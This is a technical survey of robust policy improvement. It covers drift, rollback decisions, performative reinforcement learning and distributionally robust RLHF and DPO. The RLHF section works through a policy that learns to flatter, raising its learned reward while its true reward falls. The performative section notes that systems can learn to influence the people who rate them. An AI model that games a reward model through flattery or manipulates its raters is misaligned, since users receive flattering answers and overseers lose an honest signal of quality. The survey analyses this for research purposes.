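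For a state-action-rectangular set, the worst-case value stays the same when the environment drifts within the set. Iyengar proved a version of this in 2005, according to the survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. If the policy depends only on the current state, the same next-state probabilities are worst every time it takes a given action in a given state, because the future looks the same as on the last visit. The adversary therefore gains nothing by varying them. In the retention example, the new policy's worst-case value of 5.94 holds even if its staying probability changes every week, as long as that probability never drops below 0.84.

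Grand-Clément's notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, extend the comparison to other sets. Fixed and changing adversaries also give the same answer for a closed, convex set that is rectangular by state, if the changing adversary chooses before seeing the planner's action. The answers can differ in two other cases.

The first involves learning. In the earlier example with one good and one bad action, memory raised the planner's value from 4.87 to 9.27. If the adversary can swap the two actions at any time, the memory is useless and the best guaranteed value is 4.87 again.

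The second case involves sets that link the states. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, a system has two states and earns 1 whenever it stays in the same state. One model always sends it to the first state, the other always sends it to the second, and U contains these two models and all their mixtures. With a discount factor of 0.95, any single model in U gives a return of at least 9.99. An adversary that alternates between the two models can make the system change state at every step, so the return is zero.

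Drift weakens the case for linked sets. Grand-Clément proves that if a changing adversary can see the current state before it chooses, it can do as much damage with a linked set as with the smallest rectangular set that contains it. The links help only if the environment stays fixed or the adversary has to choose without knowing the state.

The guarantee covers variation within U, but not drift that carries the environment out of U. If the new policy's staying probability starts at 0.94 and falls by half a percentage point with each new group of users, it reaches 0.84, the lower limit of U, after 20 groups, and any further fall ends the guarantee. A planner can enlarge U to allow for drift, but should do so for the current policy as well. After the 500-user trial, the robust planner kept the current policy because its worst case was 10.26, against 9.52 for the new one. If drift could lower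 both staying probabilities by a further five percentage points, the worst cases would be 6.90 for the current policy and 6.92 for the new one. The new policy becomes very slightly better because collecting more reward now is more valuable when users may leave soon under either policy.

### Sudden change

Another approach assumes that the environment stays stable for a while, changes abruptly at an unknown time, and then stays stable again. The system tries to detect each change and then starts learning again. *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a method that searches a log for the latest change and trains only on the data after it. In simulations with an abrupt change at step 50, its estimates of when the change happened clustered around the correct step. But a company that needs 8,200 visits to approve a policy has to start counting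 again after each change.

Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026) run this process on a live system in *DARLING*. At regular intervals, their algorithm takes random actions for a whole episode and uses the results only to check whether any reward or transition probability has changed. If one has, the algorithm discards what it has learned and starts again. They prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, no method can do better in the worst case on problems with a manageable number of states.

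The proof requires enough time between changes and a minimum chance of reaching every state by random actions. If the rarest state appears in 1% of random episodes and there are ten actions, each action in that state is observed about once per thousand random episodes. A large service could collect that many episodes quickly, but its users would get random recommendations during them.

Gerogiannis and colleagues also found an error in the proof behind MASTER, the leading earlier method of this type. In their simplest tests, MASTER would have needed more than 10¹⁹ episodes before its detector could raise an alarm. DARLING earned the highest total reward on all ten of their benchmarks, some of which averaged 659 changes in 50,000 episodes. Almost none of these tests met the conditions of DARLING's proof, so they support it as a practical tool but don't confirm its guarantee. DARLING also has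 no guarantee relative to a baseline. A restart discards everything it has learned, so a company might want to show users the fallback while it learns again.

### Changes that leave no trace

A monitor can miss a change if the current policy never does anything that would reveal it. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, study robots with a weakened motor that the present task doesn't use. The data look the same as they would if the motor were sound, so further monitoring of that task won't reveal the fault, yet the next task may depend on that motor. An unused fallback has the same problem. If the app has shown only articles for a year, its logs contain no sign that people have stopped clicking on clips.

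Nguyen and Huynh's system makes a few deliberate test movements to find the fault and estimate how bad it is. For each possible task, it then adjusts its policy and computes

lower bound = predicted return − √((1 − α)/α) × standard deviation,

where α is the tolerated chance of error. It uses the adjusted policy if the bound reaches a set minimum and the fallback otherwise. With α = 0.05, the multiplier is 4.36. A feed with a predicted value of 11.21 and a standard deviation of 0.5 would get a bound of 9.03, which fails a minimum of 9.76. If the prediction errors followed a bell curve, a multiplier of 1.64 would be enough and the feed would pass with 10.39. The larger multiplier is safe for any shape of error, but only if the predicted mean and standard deviation are right. The method also assumes that at most one part has changed. And the rule compares the new policy with a fixed minimum,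 so it can hand control to a fallback that has become even worse.

### Deciding whether to revert

A drop in performance is a poor reason to revert if the fallback's performance has dropped just as much. Suppose a company has switched to the new feed, and a slow season then lowers both staying probabilities by two percentage points. The new feed's value drops from 11.21 to 9.52, which would set off many alarms. But the old feed's value has dropped from 10.26 to 8.58, so reverting would lose another 0.94 per user.

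Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026), in *Deciding When to Decide*, design an alarm for drift. It estimates how much worse the current decision is than the best one under present conditions, and goes off only if the gap clearly exceeds a tolerance. The method uses half of the recent data to find a better decision and the other half to measure the gap. One of their examples is the boundary between two police districts. If demand grows evenly everywhere, a standard test would detect a change in the data, but the old boundary would still be the best one. The boundary needs redrawing if demand moves to one corner.

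In simulations and a study of police zones, this alarm separated harmful changes from harmless ones more reliably than tests based only on the data. It controls false alarms approximately, and the control improves with sample size. It also requires a formula for how well any alternative would do under the new conditions, which a planner may have for police zones. A company seldom has such a formula for feeds, but it can use the random group of users it keeps on the old feed for comparison. With 10,000 people in that group, each week's estimate of the old feed's staying probability is accurate to within about 0.4 percentage points.

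A system that detects drift in time must still choose how to respond. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) compares three responses for prediction models. The paper's system retrains only if it detects drift, has enough recent outcomes to learn from, and finds that the current model has got worse. If it detects drift but the other conditions are not met, it alerts a person. It first tests each retrained model on part of the traffic (a canary test) and rolls back to the previous model if the new one fails. Rolling back should help most when the apparent drift is a data fault, such as a broken sensor, because retraining would then fit the model to faulty data.

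Sadeghian and colleagues expected this cautious system never to do meaningfully worse than simpler ones, but their results on 13 data streams contradicted that. When the penalty for retraining was low, frequent retraining worked better. When retraining was penalized as much as one wrong prediction, removing the canary test, and with it the rollback, improved results on 11 of the 13 streams. At higher penalties, the cautious system beat three simpler policies at once on four streams, each within a limited range of penalties. On the stream built to show the value of rolling back from corrupted data, it did roll back but still lost to systems that simply retrained.

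One likely reason is that the previous model was fitted to conditions that no longer hold, and the canary test delays its replacement. The scoring treats every wrong prediction as equally bad, so a company whose new model could do serious harm has more reason to keep the canary test than these scores suggest. But it should not assume the older version is safer after the environment has changed.

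## What happens to the guarantees when users respond to the policy?

Users can change in response to the policy as well as through drift. When they do, releasing the policy makes conditions differ from those in which the company tested it.

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* reports an experiment designed to detect this. The researchers built a music player, recruited 750 people online and analysed the behaviour of 657 of them over two five-minute listening sessions. They told half the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end, and told the other half that the aim was to learn what music people in general like. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song. The rest got no new information.

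Everyone heard songs drawn at random from the same pool, so only people's beliefs about the algorithm differed. Participants who thought it was tracking likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who thought it was tracking listening time. People who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than people who didn't, and skipped 3.0 more songs in the first five seconds. They also made 6.9 more clicks on controls such as the pause button. The instructions never mentioned those clicks, so a wish to please the researchers is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

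Nearly half the participants said in a survey afterwards that they steer the algorithms on real platforms too. Some browse in private mode or keep separate accounts for different moods. The size of the effect may not carry over to a real app, where nobody tells users what the algorithm is tracking.

This behaviour undermines off-policy evaluation. Importance weighting corrects for differences in how often the two policies take each action, but it assumes that people react to a given action the same way under both. In the experiment, every importance weight would be 1, because the player chose songs the same way for everyone. A company using a log from the listening-time group would have predicted 6.4 ratings per person for the other group, a little over half the true number.

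### A reaction that earlier data cannot show

Suppose the new policy in the retention example really did keep 94% of its users each week during the trial. After the full release, users learn how the pushier feed works and tire of it, and weekly retention falls to 90%. The policy is then worth 1.2/(1 − 0.95 × 0.90) = 8.28 per user, well below the current policy's 10.26.

As with drift, a larger trial would not have helped. With 50,000 users instead of 500, the interval for the staying probability would narrow to about 0.938 to 0.942, which is even further from 0.90. The new policy needs a staying probability of at least 0.9295, so the decision reverses if users' reaction lowers that probability by just over one percentage point.

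The reaction may also affect the old feed. Suppose the pushier feed makes people trust the app less, so that the old feed would at first keep only 91% of them if the company brought it back. The table shows what each policy is worth per user while users stay in the given condition.

| Users' condition | Current policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| As they are under the current policy | 10.26 | 11.21 |
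| As they become under the new policy | 7.38 | 8.28 |

The new policy is better in both rows, so a planner that always compares policies on the latest data will switch to it and never switch back. But the company's earnings per user fall from 10.26 to 8.28.

The small comparison group recommended in the last section might not reveal the loss. If distrust spreads to people who still have the old feed, perhaps through friends or news coverage, their staying probability will be 91% and the old feed will seem to be worth only 7.38. A brief rollback would be misleading in the same way, because trust takes time to recover. The comparison is accurate only if users react only to the feed they see themselves.

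### Stable policies and optimal policies

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied prediction models that change the data they are meant to predict. A bank's credit score is an example, since applicants rearrange their finances to suit it. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to Markov decision processes. (Because the policy can change the rewards as well as the transition probabilities, the framework includes systems that learn to influence the people who rate them.)

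Write V(π, π′) for the return of policy π in the environment that policy π′ produces. Mandal and colleagues distinguish two goals:

- A policy π is performatively stable if no other policy does better in the environment that π produces. In symbols, V(π, π) ≥ V(π′, π) for every π′.
- A policy π is performatively optimal if no other policy does better once each has produced its own environment. In symbols, V(π, π) ≥ V(π′, π′) for every π′.

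In the table, the new policy is stable and the current one is optimal.

Mandal and colleagues show that the stable policy and the best policy can differ even in a problem with one state and two actions. Their example can be pictured as an app that shows an article with probability θ and a clip otherwise. An article earns a reward of 0.5 − 0.2θ and a clip earns 0.5 + 0.2θ, perhaps because an occasional article makes the clips more enjoyable. Showing articles a quarter of the time earns 0.525 per step on average, which is the best possible. But clips then earn 0.55 and articles only 0.45, so a planner that retrains on the data drops the articles. The clips lose their extra appeal, and the average reward falls to 0.5. Showing only clips is stable because both actions earn the same when there are no articles, so retraining gives no reason to change the policy.

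*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* describes a simulation in which retraining made no progress. The simulation had five states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.95, and the reward for an action equalled the probability with which the policy chose it. Always choosing the same action would therefore give a reward of 1 per step, for a return of 20. Choosing uniformly at random gives 0.25 per step, for a return of 5. The retraining algorithm started from the uniform policy, under which every action had the same reward, and stayed there for all 401 rounds.

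Along with the starting point, the cause was a bonus that the algorithm gave the policy for randomising. Researchers often add this bonus to encourage exploration and help training converge. If a policy gave one action a probability of 90% in every state, retraining with the bonus would lower that probability to 65% after one full round and 49% after two, and the policy would then drift back to uniform. Without the bonus, retraining would raise the probability to 100% and reach the best return.

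The paper's own method moved away from the uniform policy and reached higher returns. It tries many slight variations of the current policy, measures the return of each in the environment it produces, and moves the policy in the direction that improves the return. The researchers prove that this finds a nearly optimal policy if the environment changes smoothly with the policy, every state gets enough visits, and the bonus outweighs the strength of the response.

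The number of measurements would make this method difficult for a company to use. Each step of the simulation tested two policies for each of 1,000 random directions, and the whole run needed about 800,000 evaluations. An evaluation is a short calculation in a simulator, but with real users the company would have to release each policy and wait for people to adjust to it.

### When retraining settles down

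Retraining may not even reach a stable policy. Suppose distrust affects only the new feed, so the old one would keep 95% of users at any time. After the switch, the planner estimates the old feed's value at 10.26 and the new feed's at 8.28, so it goes back to the old feed. Once users forget their annoyance, the new feed's estimated value returns to 11.21 and the planner switches again. This cycle can go on indefinitely.

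The early convergence results rule this out by limiting how strongly the environment responds. Perdomo and colleagues' theorem says that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β,

where ε is the sensitivity, meaning how far the data shift for each unit of change in the model. Here γ is not the discount factor but the minimum curvature of the loss that training minimises, and β limits how fast the slope of that loss changes with the model or the data.

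A model that predicts how many minutes people will watch a video shows why this works. With squared error as the loss, γ and β are both 1, so the sensitivity must be below 1. Suppose people watch for 4 minutes plus half a minute for every minute predicted, because the app promotes videos with high predictions. Starting from a prediction of 4, retraining gives 6, then 7, then 7.5, approaching 8. If every predicted minute added 1.2 minutes instead, the predictions would be 4, 8.8, 14.6, 21.5 and keep growing.

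*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) adds that a convex loss without the minimum curvature is not enough to guarantee that retraining converges. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), there is no such guarantee if any of the theorem's conditions on curvature, smoothness and sensitivity fails.

Mandal and colleagues prove a similar theorem for policies. They subtract a penalty from the return, equal to λ/2 times the sum of squared visit counts, where each count is the discounted number of times the policy takes an action in a state. This favours policies that spread their visits widely. Retraining on the penalised return converges if

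λ > 12·S^1.5·(2ε_r + 5S·ε_p)/(1 − γ)⁴,

where S is the number of states, γ is the discount factor again, and ε_r and ε_p are the sensitivities of the rewards and the transition probabilities to the visit counts.

For ten states and a discount factor of 0.95, with ε_r = 0.01 and transitions that don't respond to the policy, the penalty λ must exceed 1.2 million. Rewards of at most 1 per step have a discounted sum of at most 20, so a planner with a penalty that large would spread its visits as evenly as it could and practically ignore the rewards. The condition is only sufficient, so a much smaller penalty may work in practice, but the theorem would no longer apply.

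These results assume that the environment finishes reacting before the next round of training. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Rank and colleagues (2024) instead let the environment adjust gradually and proposed a delayed form of retraining that reaches a stable policy faster.

The retention example shows why a delay can help. Suppose the new feed's staying probability starts at 0.94 and each month moves a fifth of the remaining distance to 0.90. After one month it is 0.932, and a company that reviewed the change then would approve it, because the new feed's estimated value is still higher than the old one's, at 10.47 against 10.26. The estimate falls to 9.94 after two months and eventually to 8.28.

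Some of the feedback may also be fake. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic, 2025) studies retraining when an adversary can replace a fraction of the training data with anything, as someone with many fake accounts might do to a recommender. Its version of retraining limits the influence of extreme data points and converges to an approximately stable policy. The remaining error grows with the square root of the corrupted fraction, so reducing fake data from 4% to 1% halves the error. The method needs data on every action in every state, and the stable policy it aims for may still be a poor one.

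### Stability without a limit on the response

A limit on users' sensitivity to the policy is hard to verify and sometimes doesn't hold. People may tolerate more and more notifications and then suddenly turn them all off. In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) asks how much retraining can achieve if the response can be any function of the policy, including one with sudden jumps.

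The answer involves mixtures of policies, where the system draws one policy at random from a list at the start of each episode and the environment responds to the policy drawn. This fits an app where each user reacts only to their own version of the feed, but not one where users react to what they hear about the app in general, a case Mandal leaves out.

A mixture is globally stable if no single alternative policy would have done better, on average, in the environments that the mixture's policies produced. It is locally stable if no alternative looks better when the gains and losses in each state are weighted by how often the mixture's policies visit that state, instead of how often the alternative would. For a single policy, local stability means that no small change would help in the environment the policy produces.

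Mandal proves that a simple algorithm approaches local stability whatever the response:

1. Start with a policy that chooses uniformly at random in every state.
2. Release it, and measure the value of each action in each state and how often users reach that state.
3. Raise the probability of the better actions, by more in states that users reach often.
4. Repeat for T rounds, then use a mixture that draws one of the T policies at random.

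The possible gain from a local change is then at most

[1/(1 − γ)²] · √(S·log A/(2T)),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The proof needs no assumption about users, but the bound shrinks slowly. With ten states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.95, about 1.1 million rounds bring it down to 1, when returns cannot exceed 20. At Cursor's fastest pace, that would take over 600 years. Real problems may converge much faster than this worst-case bound.

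Mandal's counterexample shows that global stability is not guaranteed. In it, a user must pass through a chain of stages to reach a reward at the end. At each stage, one action always keeps the user and the other sometimes loses them for good. The safe action is the same at every stage, but it depends on the policy, because the environment always makes the action the policy chooses more often the risky one.

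Suppose there are ten stages, the risky action loses 20% of users, and we have a mixture of two policies that both choose almost at random, one leaning slightly towards action 1 and the other towards action 2. Each action is then safe half the time. The table shows the share of users who reach the end.

| Policy | If action 1 is safe | If action 2 is safe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random at every stage | 35% | 35% | 35% |
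| Action 1 at one stage, random at the rest | 39% | 31% | 35% |
| Action 1 at every stage | 100% | 11% | 55% |

Changing a single stage does not raise the average, so the mixture is locally stable. Changing all ten stages together raises the average to 55%, because the chances of surviving each stage multiply and one perfect run more than makes up for one terrible run. So the mixture is not globally stable, and Mandal proves that no other mixture is either.

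If a company switched to action 1, the environment would change so that action 2 was the safe one, and only 11% of users would reach the end. The company therefore should not conclude that it ought to switch. Even global stability doesn't measure what would happen after a switch, because it compares the alternative with the mixture in environments that the mixture produced.

Approximate global stability is possible if the response is limited in size. Mandal assumes that the transition probabilities produced by any policy lie within L1 distance ε_P of a single reference model, though they may change abruptly within that range. A variant of the algorithm then reduces the gap to a floor of at most γ·ε_P/(1 − γ)³. For example, if the staying probability can be anything from 0.90 to 0.94, the reference is 0.92 and ε_P is 0.04. With a discount factor of 0.95, the floor is at most 304, which is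 uninformative because returns cannot exceed 20.

Some floor on the gap is unavoidable. In a two-stage version of the chain, every mixture has a gap proportional to ε_P², even if the learner has unlimited data. Mandal also proves a larger gap, proportional to ε_P, but only for learners that observe a limited number of episodes. In the retention example, these lower limits are about 0.002 and 0.1. The theory therefore leaves the floor's practical size almost entirely open.

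### Putting the response inside the uncertainty set

Robust planning can cover users' reactions if the uncertainty set depends on the policy. The planner then solves

max over π of [ min over P in U(π) of R(π, P) ],

where U(π) holds the environments that policy π might plausibly produce.

A planner that instead uses one large set covering every possible reaction to any policy can make the wrong decision. Suppose a reaction could lower a feed's staying probability by four percentage points. If the set includes this drop for both feeds, their worst-case values are 7.38 for the current feed and 8.28 for the new one, so the planner switches. But if only the new feed can provoke the reaction, the current feed's value remains 10.26, and the planner should keep it.

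*Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction* (Xue and Sun, 2024) builds sets of possible responses for prediction problems. The designer starts with a response model, which predicts the distribution of the data after each possible decision. The set contains every response whose KL divergence from the model's prediction is at most ρ for every decision. If the true response is in the set, the true expected loss after release cannot exceed the worst-case expected loss over the set.

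The worst case looks hard to compute because the set contains infinitely many distributions. Xue and Sun show that it equals

min over μ ≥ 0 of [ μ·log E(e^(loss/μ)) + μρ ],

where E is the average under the response model. The planner therefore needs only data simulated from that model and a search over one number, μ.

To apply this to retention, let the loss be 1 if a user leaves in a given week and 0 otherwise. Suppose the response model predicts that the new feed's weekly staying probability will settle at 0.935 after release. The new feed would then be worth 10.74, so a planner that relies on the model would switch to it. With ρ = 0.0017, the minimum is at μ = 4.5, and the worst-case probability of leaving is 0.08. This lowers the new feed's value to 9.52 in the worst case, so the robust planner keeps the current feed. If the staying probability fell to 0.90, the true response would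 be outside the set, and the bound of 9.52 would not hold.

Xue and Sun also compare upper bounds on how far each approach can fall short of the best decision. For a planner who trusts the response model, the bound depends on the model's largest error over all possible decisions. For a robust planner, it depends on ρ and on how variable the loss is at the best decision, as long as the set covers the response to the decision the planner chose. They acknowledge that comparing the bounds doesn't prove the robust decision is better, because either may be loose.

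A KL set cannot include a reaction to which the response model assigns zero probability. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (Wang, Wang and Johansson, 2026) uses Wasserstein sets, which can include credit applicants with profiles that nobody had before. It also lets the size of the set depend on the decision, so a designer could allow for a small reaction to a minor adjustment and a much larger one to a redesign.

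Their algorithms repeatedly release a model, collect new data, find the worst distribution near those data, and retrain the model on it. Under conditions on curvature, smoothness and sensitivity like those described earlier, this process converges to a stable model. *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for another broad family of sets. In the paper's experiment on people who adapt to a classifier, robust retraining converged faster than ordinary retraining and did better on new data.

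However, these retraining methods protect against users' reaction to the next model only if that reaction is small. In each round, the set is built around data gathered under the current model, and it stays fixed while the algorithm chooses the next one. It therefore covers sampling error in users' reaction to the current model. Xue and Sun's method does consider the reaction to each candidate before release, but it needs a response model to start from.

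Reactions can also build up over several decisions. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) gives the example of American colleges that made admission tests optional during the pandemic. Demand for test preparation fell, and so did its price, while families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. This year's admission rule therefore affects how much it costs next year's applicants to improve each part of an application without becoming better students.

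In one model, a college knows what it costs applicants to game its admissions rule this year and has a set of plausible costs for next year, which depends on this year's rule. It chooses the rule that minimises this year's errors plus the worst-case errors next year, when it will see the new costs and can choose again. In experiments on synthetic data and on data built from real admissions statistics, this rule was somewhat less accurate in the first year but more accurate in the second. It also reduced gaming by making it more costly later. The benefit depends on a believable set of future costs, and the method requires those costs to take a particular mathematical form.

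### Is the new policy still better than the old one?

None of the convergence results above guarantees safe policy improvement once users have reacted. Retraining can converge to a stable policy that is worse than the one it started from, as it did in the table of feeds. A performatively optimal policy is at least as good as the baseline by definition, but searching for one involves releasing many policies, any of which may be worse than the baseline.

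*When Better Gets Worse* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to addressing this question. It covers systems that repeatedly propose changes to their own policy and use an easily run test to decide which to adopt. If the test's estimate of each policy's value, in the environment that policy produces, is wrong by at most e, then the estimated improvement from a change is wrong by at most 2e. A change that appears to gain more than 2e is therefore an improvement.

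In the retention example, the new policy appeared to gain 0.95 per user, so e would have to be below 0.475, but the users' reaction made the estimate of the new policy wrong by 2.93. To know e in advance, the company would have to know how strongly users would react, which is what it was trying to find out.

A test that is accurate on average does not guarantee that the changes it approves are improvements. Suppose 100 policies have true values spaced evenly from 0 to 1, and the test scores them all correctly except for two neighbours, whose values it swaps. Its average error is only 0.0002. But if the system proposes only switches from the better of those two policies to the worse, the test will approve them, and every change the system adopts will make things worse.

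Wang, Yuan and colleagues measured such reversals in simulated games. In a simplified form of poker, 2.5% of the changes that passed the test made the policy worse after opponents had adapted for one step, and 51.7% did after eight steps. Poker opponents try to win, so these figures don't predict how often users would reverse an improvement, but they show that a brief test can miss most of the reaction to a change.

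The researchers propose using a limited set of realistic evaluations on the candidate changes whose results are most likely to affect the decision. In a driving simulator with eight candidates, this reduced the average loss from choosing the wrong one from 0.0435 to 0.0055, compared with dividing the evaluations evenly. The advantage was small in one of their three multi-agent games and uncertain in another. The method can keep the existing policy, but it doesn't guarantee that a new policy it selects is better.

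No established method seems to guarantee improvement over a baseline when users respond to the policy, unless it assumes a limit on that response. With such a limit, the earlier tests still work after an adjustment. Suppose a trial of 50,000 users shows that the new feed's staying probability was at least 0.938 before any reaction. The feed needs at least 0.9295 to match the current one, so the company can safely switch if it is confident that the reaction will lower that probability by less than 0.85 percentage points. The evidence for this has to come from outside the trial, such as from past releases of similar changes.

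A company could also measure the reaction directly by giving the new feed to everyone in a few randomly chosen cities and waiting until people's habits settle. This would capture reactions that appear only when friends and local businesses have the new feed too. But a trial in ten cities provides closer to ten observations than hundreds of thousands, and ordinary differences between cities could easily exceed the one percentage point that decides the matter here.

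## Can language models be trained to withstand shifts in user preferences?

Developers usually train a chatbot on people's choices between pairs of responses, but the people who later use it may choose differently. They may come from another country, ask about other subjects or change their minds. Several research groups have tried to prepare models for these differences by planning for the worst case.

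For a language model, the situation is the user's prompt, the action is a whole response, and the policy gives the probability of each possible response. Like much of the work on recommenders, most of this research treats each response as a separate decision, so the return is just the reward for that response.

### From comparisons to a policy

The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two steps. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, set out both before making each one robust. The first step fits a reward model, a program that scores responses. For a prompt x, it takes the chance that someone prefers response y₁ to response y₂ to be

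Pr(y₁ preferred) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. The second step then solves

max over π of [ average of r(x, y) − β·KL(π, π_ref) ],

where π_ref is a reference model, usually the same model before this stage of training. The KL divergence is averaged over prompts, and β sets the price of moving away from the reference.

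Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It uses the fact that the second step has an exact solution, in which π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β). The reward of a response therefore equals β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels when people compare two responses to the same prompt. The policy can therefore act as its own reward model. DPO minimises the average of

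ℓ = −log σ(m), where m = β·[ log(π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)) ].

Here y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one. The margin m measures how much more strongly the policy favours y⁺ over y⁻ than the reference does.

### Is the reference model a fallback?

The penalty pulls the policy towards an older model, much as a fallback would, but sometimes only weakly. Suppose the older model gives a plain answer 90% of the time and a flattering one 10% of the time, and the reward model scores the plain answer 0 and the flattering one 1. The best policy then flatters 23% of the time if the penalty's weight, β, is 1, and 99.96% of the time if β is 0.1.

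The penalty guarantees that the best policy's average score from the reward model is at least as high as the reference's, because staying with the reference incurs no penalty. This guarantee does not extend to the true reward. If flattery's true value is −1, the policy with β = 0.1 lowers the average true reward from −0.1 to about −1, while the average score from the reward model rises from 0.1 to nearly 1. Mandal and colleagues cite several studies in which training raised the learned reward and lowered the true one.

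SPIBB, described earlier, copies the old policy wherever data are scarce. The KL penalty has the same weight on every prompt, whether the reward model was trained on thousands of comparisons for that kind of prompt or none. It also limits only the average departure from the reference policy. Suppose that on one prompt in 1,000 the policy switches completely to a response that the reference gave 1% of the time. The divergence on that prompt is log(100) ≈ 4.6, but the average across all prompts rises by only 0.0046.

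The reference model does not take over when something goes wrong. A company that wants to use it as a fallback still needs a rule for when to switch and evidence that it would do better than the current model.

Some methods update the reference policy during training. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, reset it to the current policy at the start of every round, so many small departures can add up to a large departure from the original reference.

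### What the adversary may change

Robust versions of DPO keep the loss ℓ and let an adversary choose the data. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, solve

min over π of [ max over P in U of E_P(ℓ) ], where U = {P : D(P, P₀) ≤ ρ}.

P₀ is the distribution that produced the training data. Each data point has a prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred one. D is a measure of distance, ρ is the radius, and E_P is the average under P. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the planner as hedging against shifted preference data instead of shifted transition laws.

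If live users' comparisons follow a distribution in U, the policy's average loss on them cannot exceed its worst-case average loss over U. This guarantee covers how well the policy predicts users' choices between given pairs of responses. It doesn't ensure that people will like what the model writes, or that the model will do better than the reference.

*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) lets the adversary change the share of data from each group of users, the prompts within a group, and the labels, each within its own limit. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) lets the adversary change only the labels.

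| Method | What the adversary may change | Type of set |
|---|---|---|
| Mandal and colleagues | Weights of prompts or whole comparisons | Total variation |
| Xu and colleagues | Prompts, responses and labels together | KL or Wasserstein |
| Sahu and Wells | Prompts, responses and differences in reward together | KL, Wasserstein or chi-squared |
| Kim and colleagues | Labels | Chi-squared |
| Jian and Yang | Group shares, prompts and labels separately | Wasserstein |

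Jian and Yang use a rectangular set, which simplifies the computation but prepares the model for the worst prompts and the worst labels at once.

### How the sets behave in training

Total variation is half the L1 distance. In each small training batch, the adversary moves weight from the easiest comparisons (those with the lowest loss) to the hardest one. Suppose a batch has ten comparisons, each weighted 0.1. A radius of 0.2 removes the two easiest and raises the weight of the hardest to 0.3. At a radius of 0.9 or more, the model learns only from the hardest comparison, which may be hard because someone labelled it wrongly.

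A KL set makes each comparison's weight proportional to exp(ℓ/τ), where ℓ is its loss and a smaller τ means more caution. Xu and colleagues set τ to 0.005 in some tests, so a comparison whose loss was 0.01 higher than another's got 7.4 times the weight. A chi-squared set limits the average squared relative change in the probabilities. Unlike these two, a Wasserstein set can include kinds of prompts that never appear in the data.

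Solving the exact problem over a Wasserstein set is too hard for a large model, so Xu and colleagues add a penalty for losses that change quickly when the input changes slightly. Their justification for this approximation requires the set's radius to shrink as the dataset grows. That requirement suits sampling error but not a real difference between last year's users and this year's.

Robust training seems to improve with more data at the same rate as ordinary training. Sahu and Wells proved this for KL and Wasserstein versions of their own method, under simplified assumptions about the policy. Xu and colleagues had earlier derived a slower rate, with the error in the robust policy's parameters falling with the fourth root of the number of comparisons. At that rate, halving the error takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for plain DPO. Sahu and Wells found a gap in that proof,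 and their own result suggests that the slower rate came from the proof technique rather than from robustness itself.

### Doubting only the labels

Kim and colleagues argue that an adversary that controls the whole dataset can emphasise prompts and responses that are very unlikely in practice. Training the model to handle these cases then makes it perform worse on ordinary prompts. In a companion paper, *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025), they add that more data reduces uncertainty about prompts and responses but is unlikely to settle what people prefer, because annotators disagree with each other and with their own earlier judgements.

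Doubting only the labels also makes the adversary's problem easy. If a fraction q of annotators preferred the first response, the adversary can move that fraction to any p with

(p − q)²/(q(1 − q)) ≤ ρ.

The worst case is q plus or minus √(ρq(1 − q)), whichever direction contradicts the model, kept between 0 and 1. Calculating this exactly for each comparison takes almost no compute. Suppose ρ = 0.1. If eight out of ten annotators preferred the first response, the adversary lowers 80% to 67%, and the model learns a weaker preference. If only six out of ten preferred it, the range runs from 45% to 75%, which includes an even split, so the safest choice is to learn no preference.

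However, the method has no effect when each comparison has a single vote, because q is then 0 or 1, the adversary cannot change it, and the loss is the same as in plain DPO. A product that asks each user once which answer they prefer would have to assume some error rate for the method to make a difference.

Jian and Yang let an adversary reverse up to a fraction ρ of the labels. Plain DPO pushes the margin m up without limit, while their version of DPO has a best margin of log((1 − ρ)/ρ), or 2.9 for ρ = 0.05. This still allows a large departure from the reference model. With β = 0.1, the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one can grow by a factor of about 6 trillion, although this is less extreme than it sounds for long texts because each one has a tiny probability.

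### Gains and costs in the experiments

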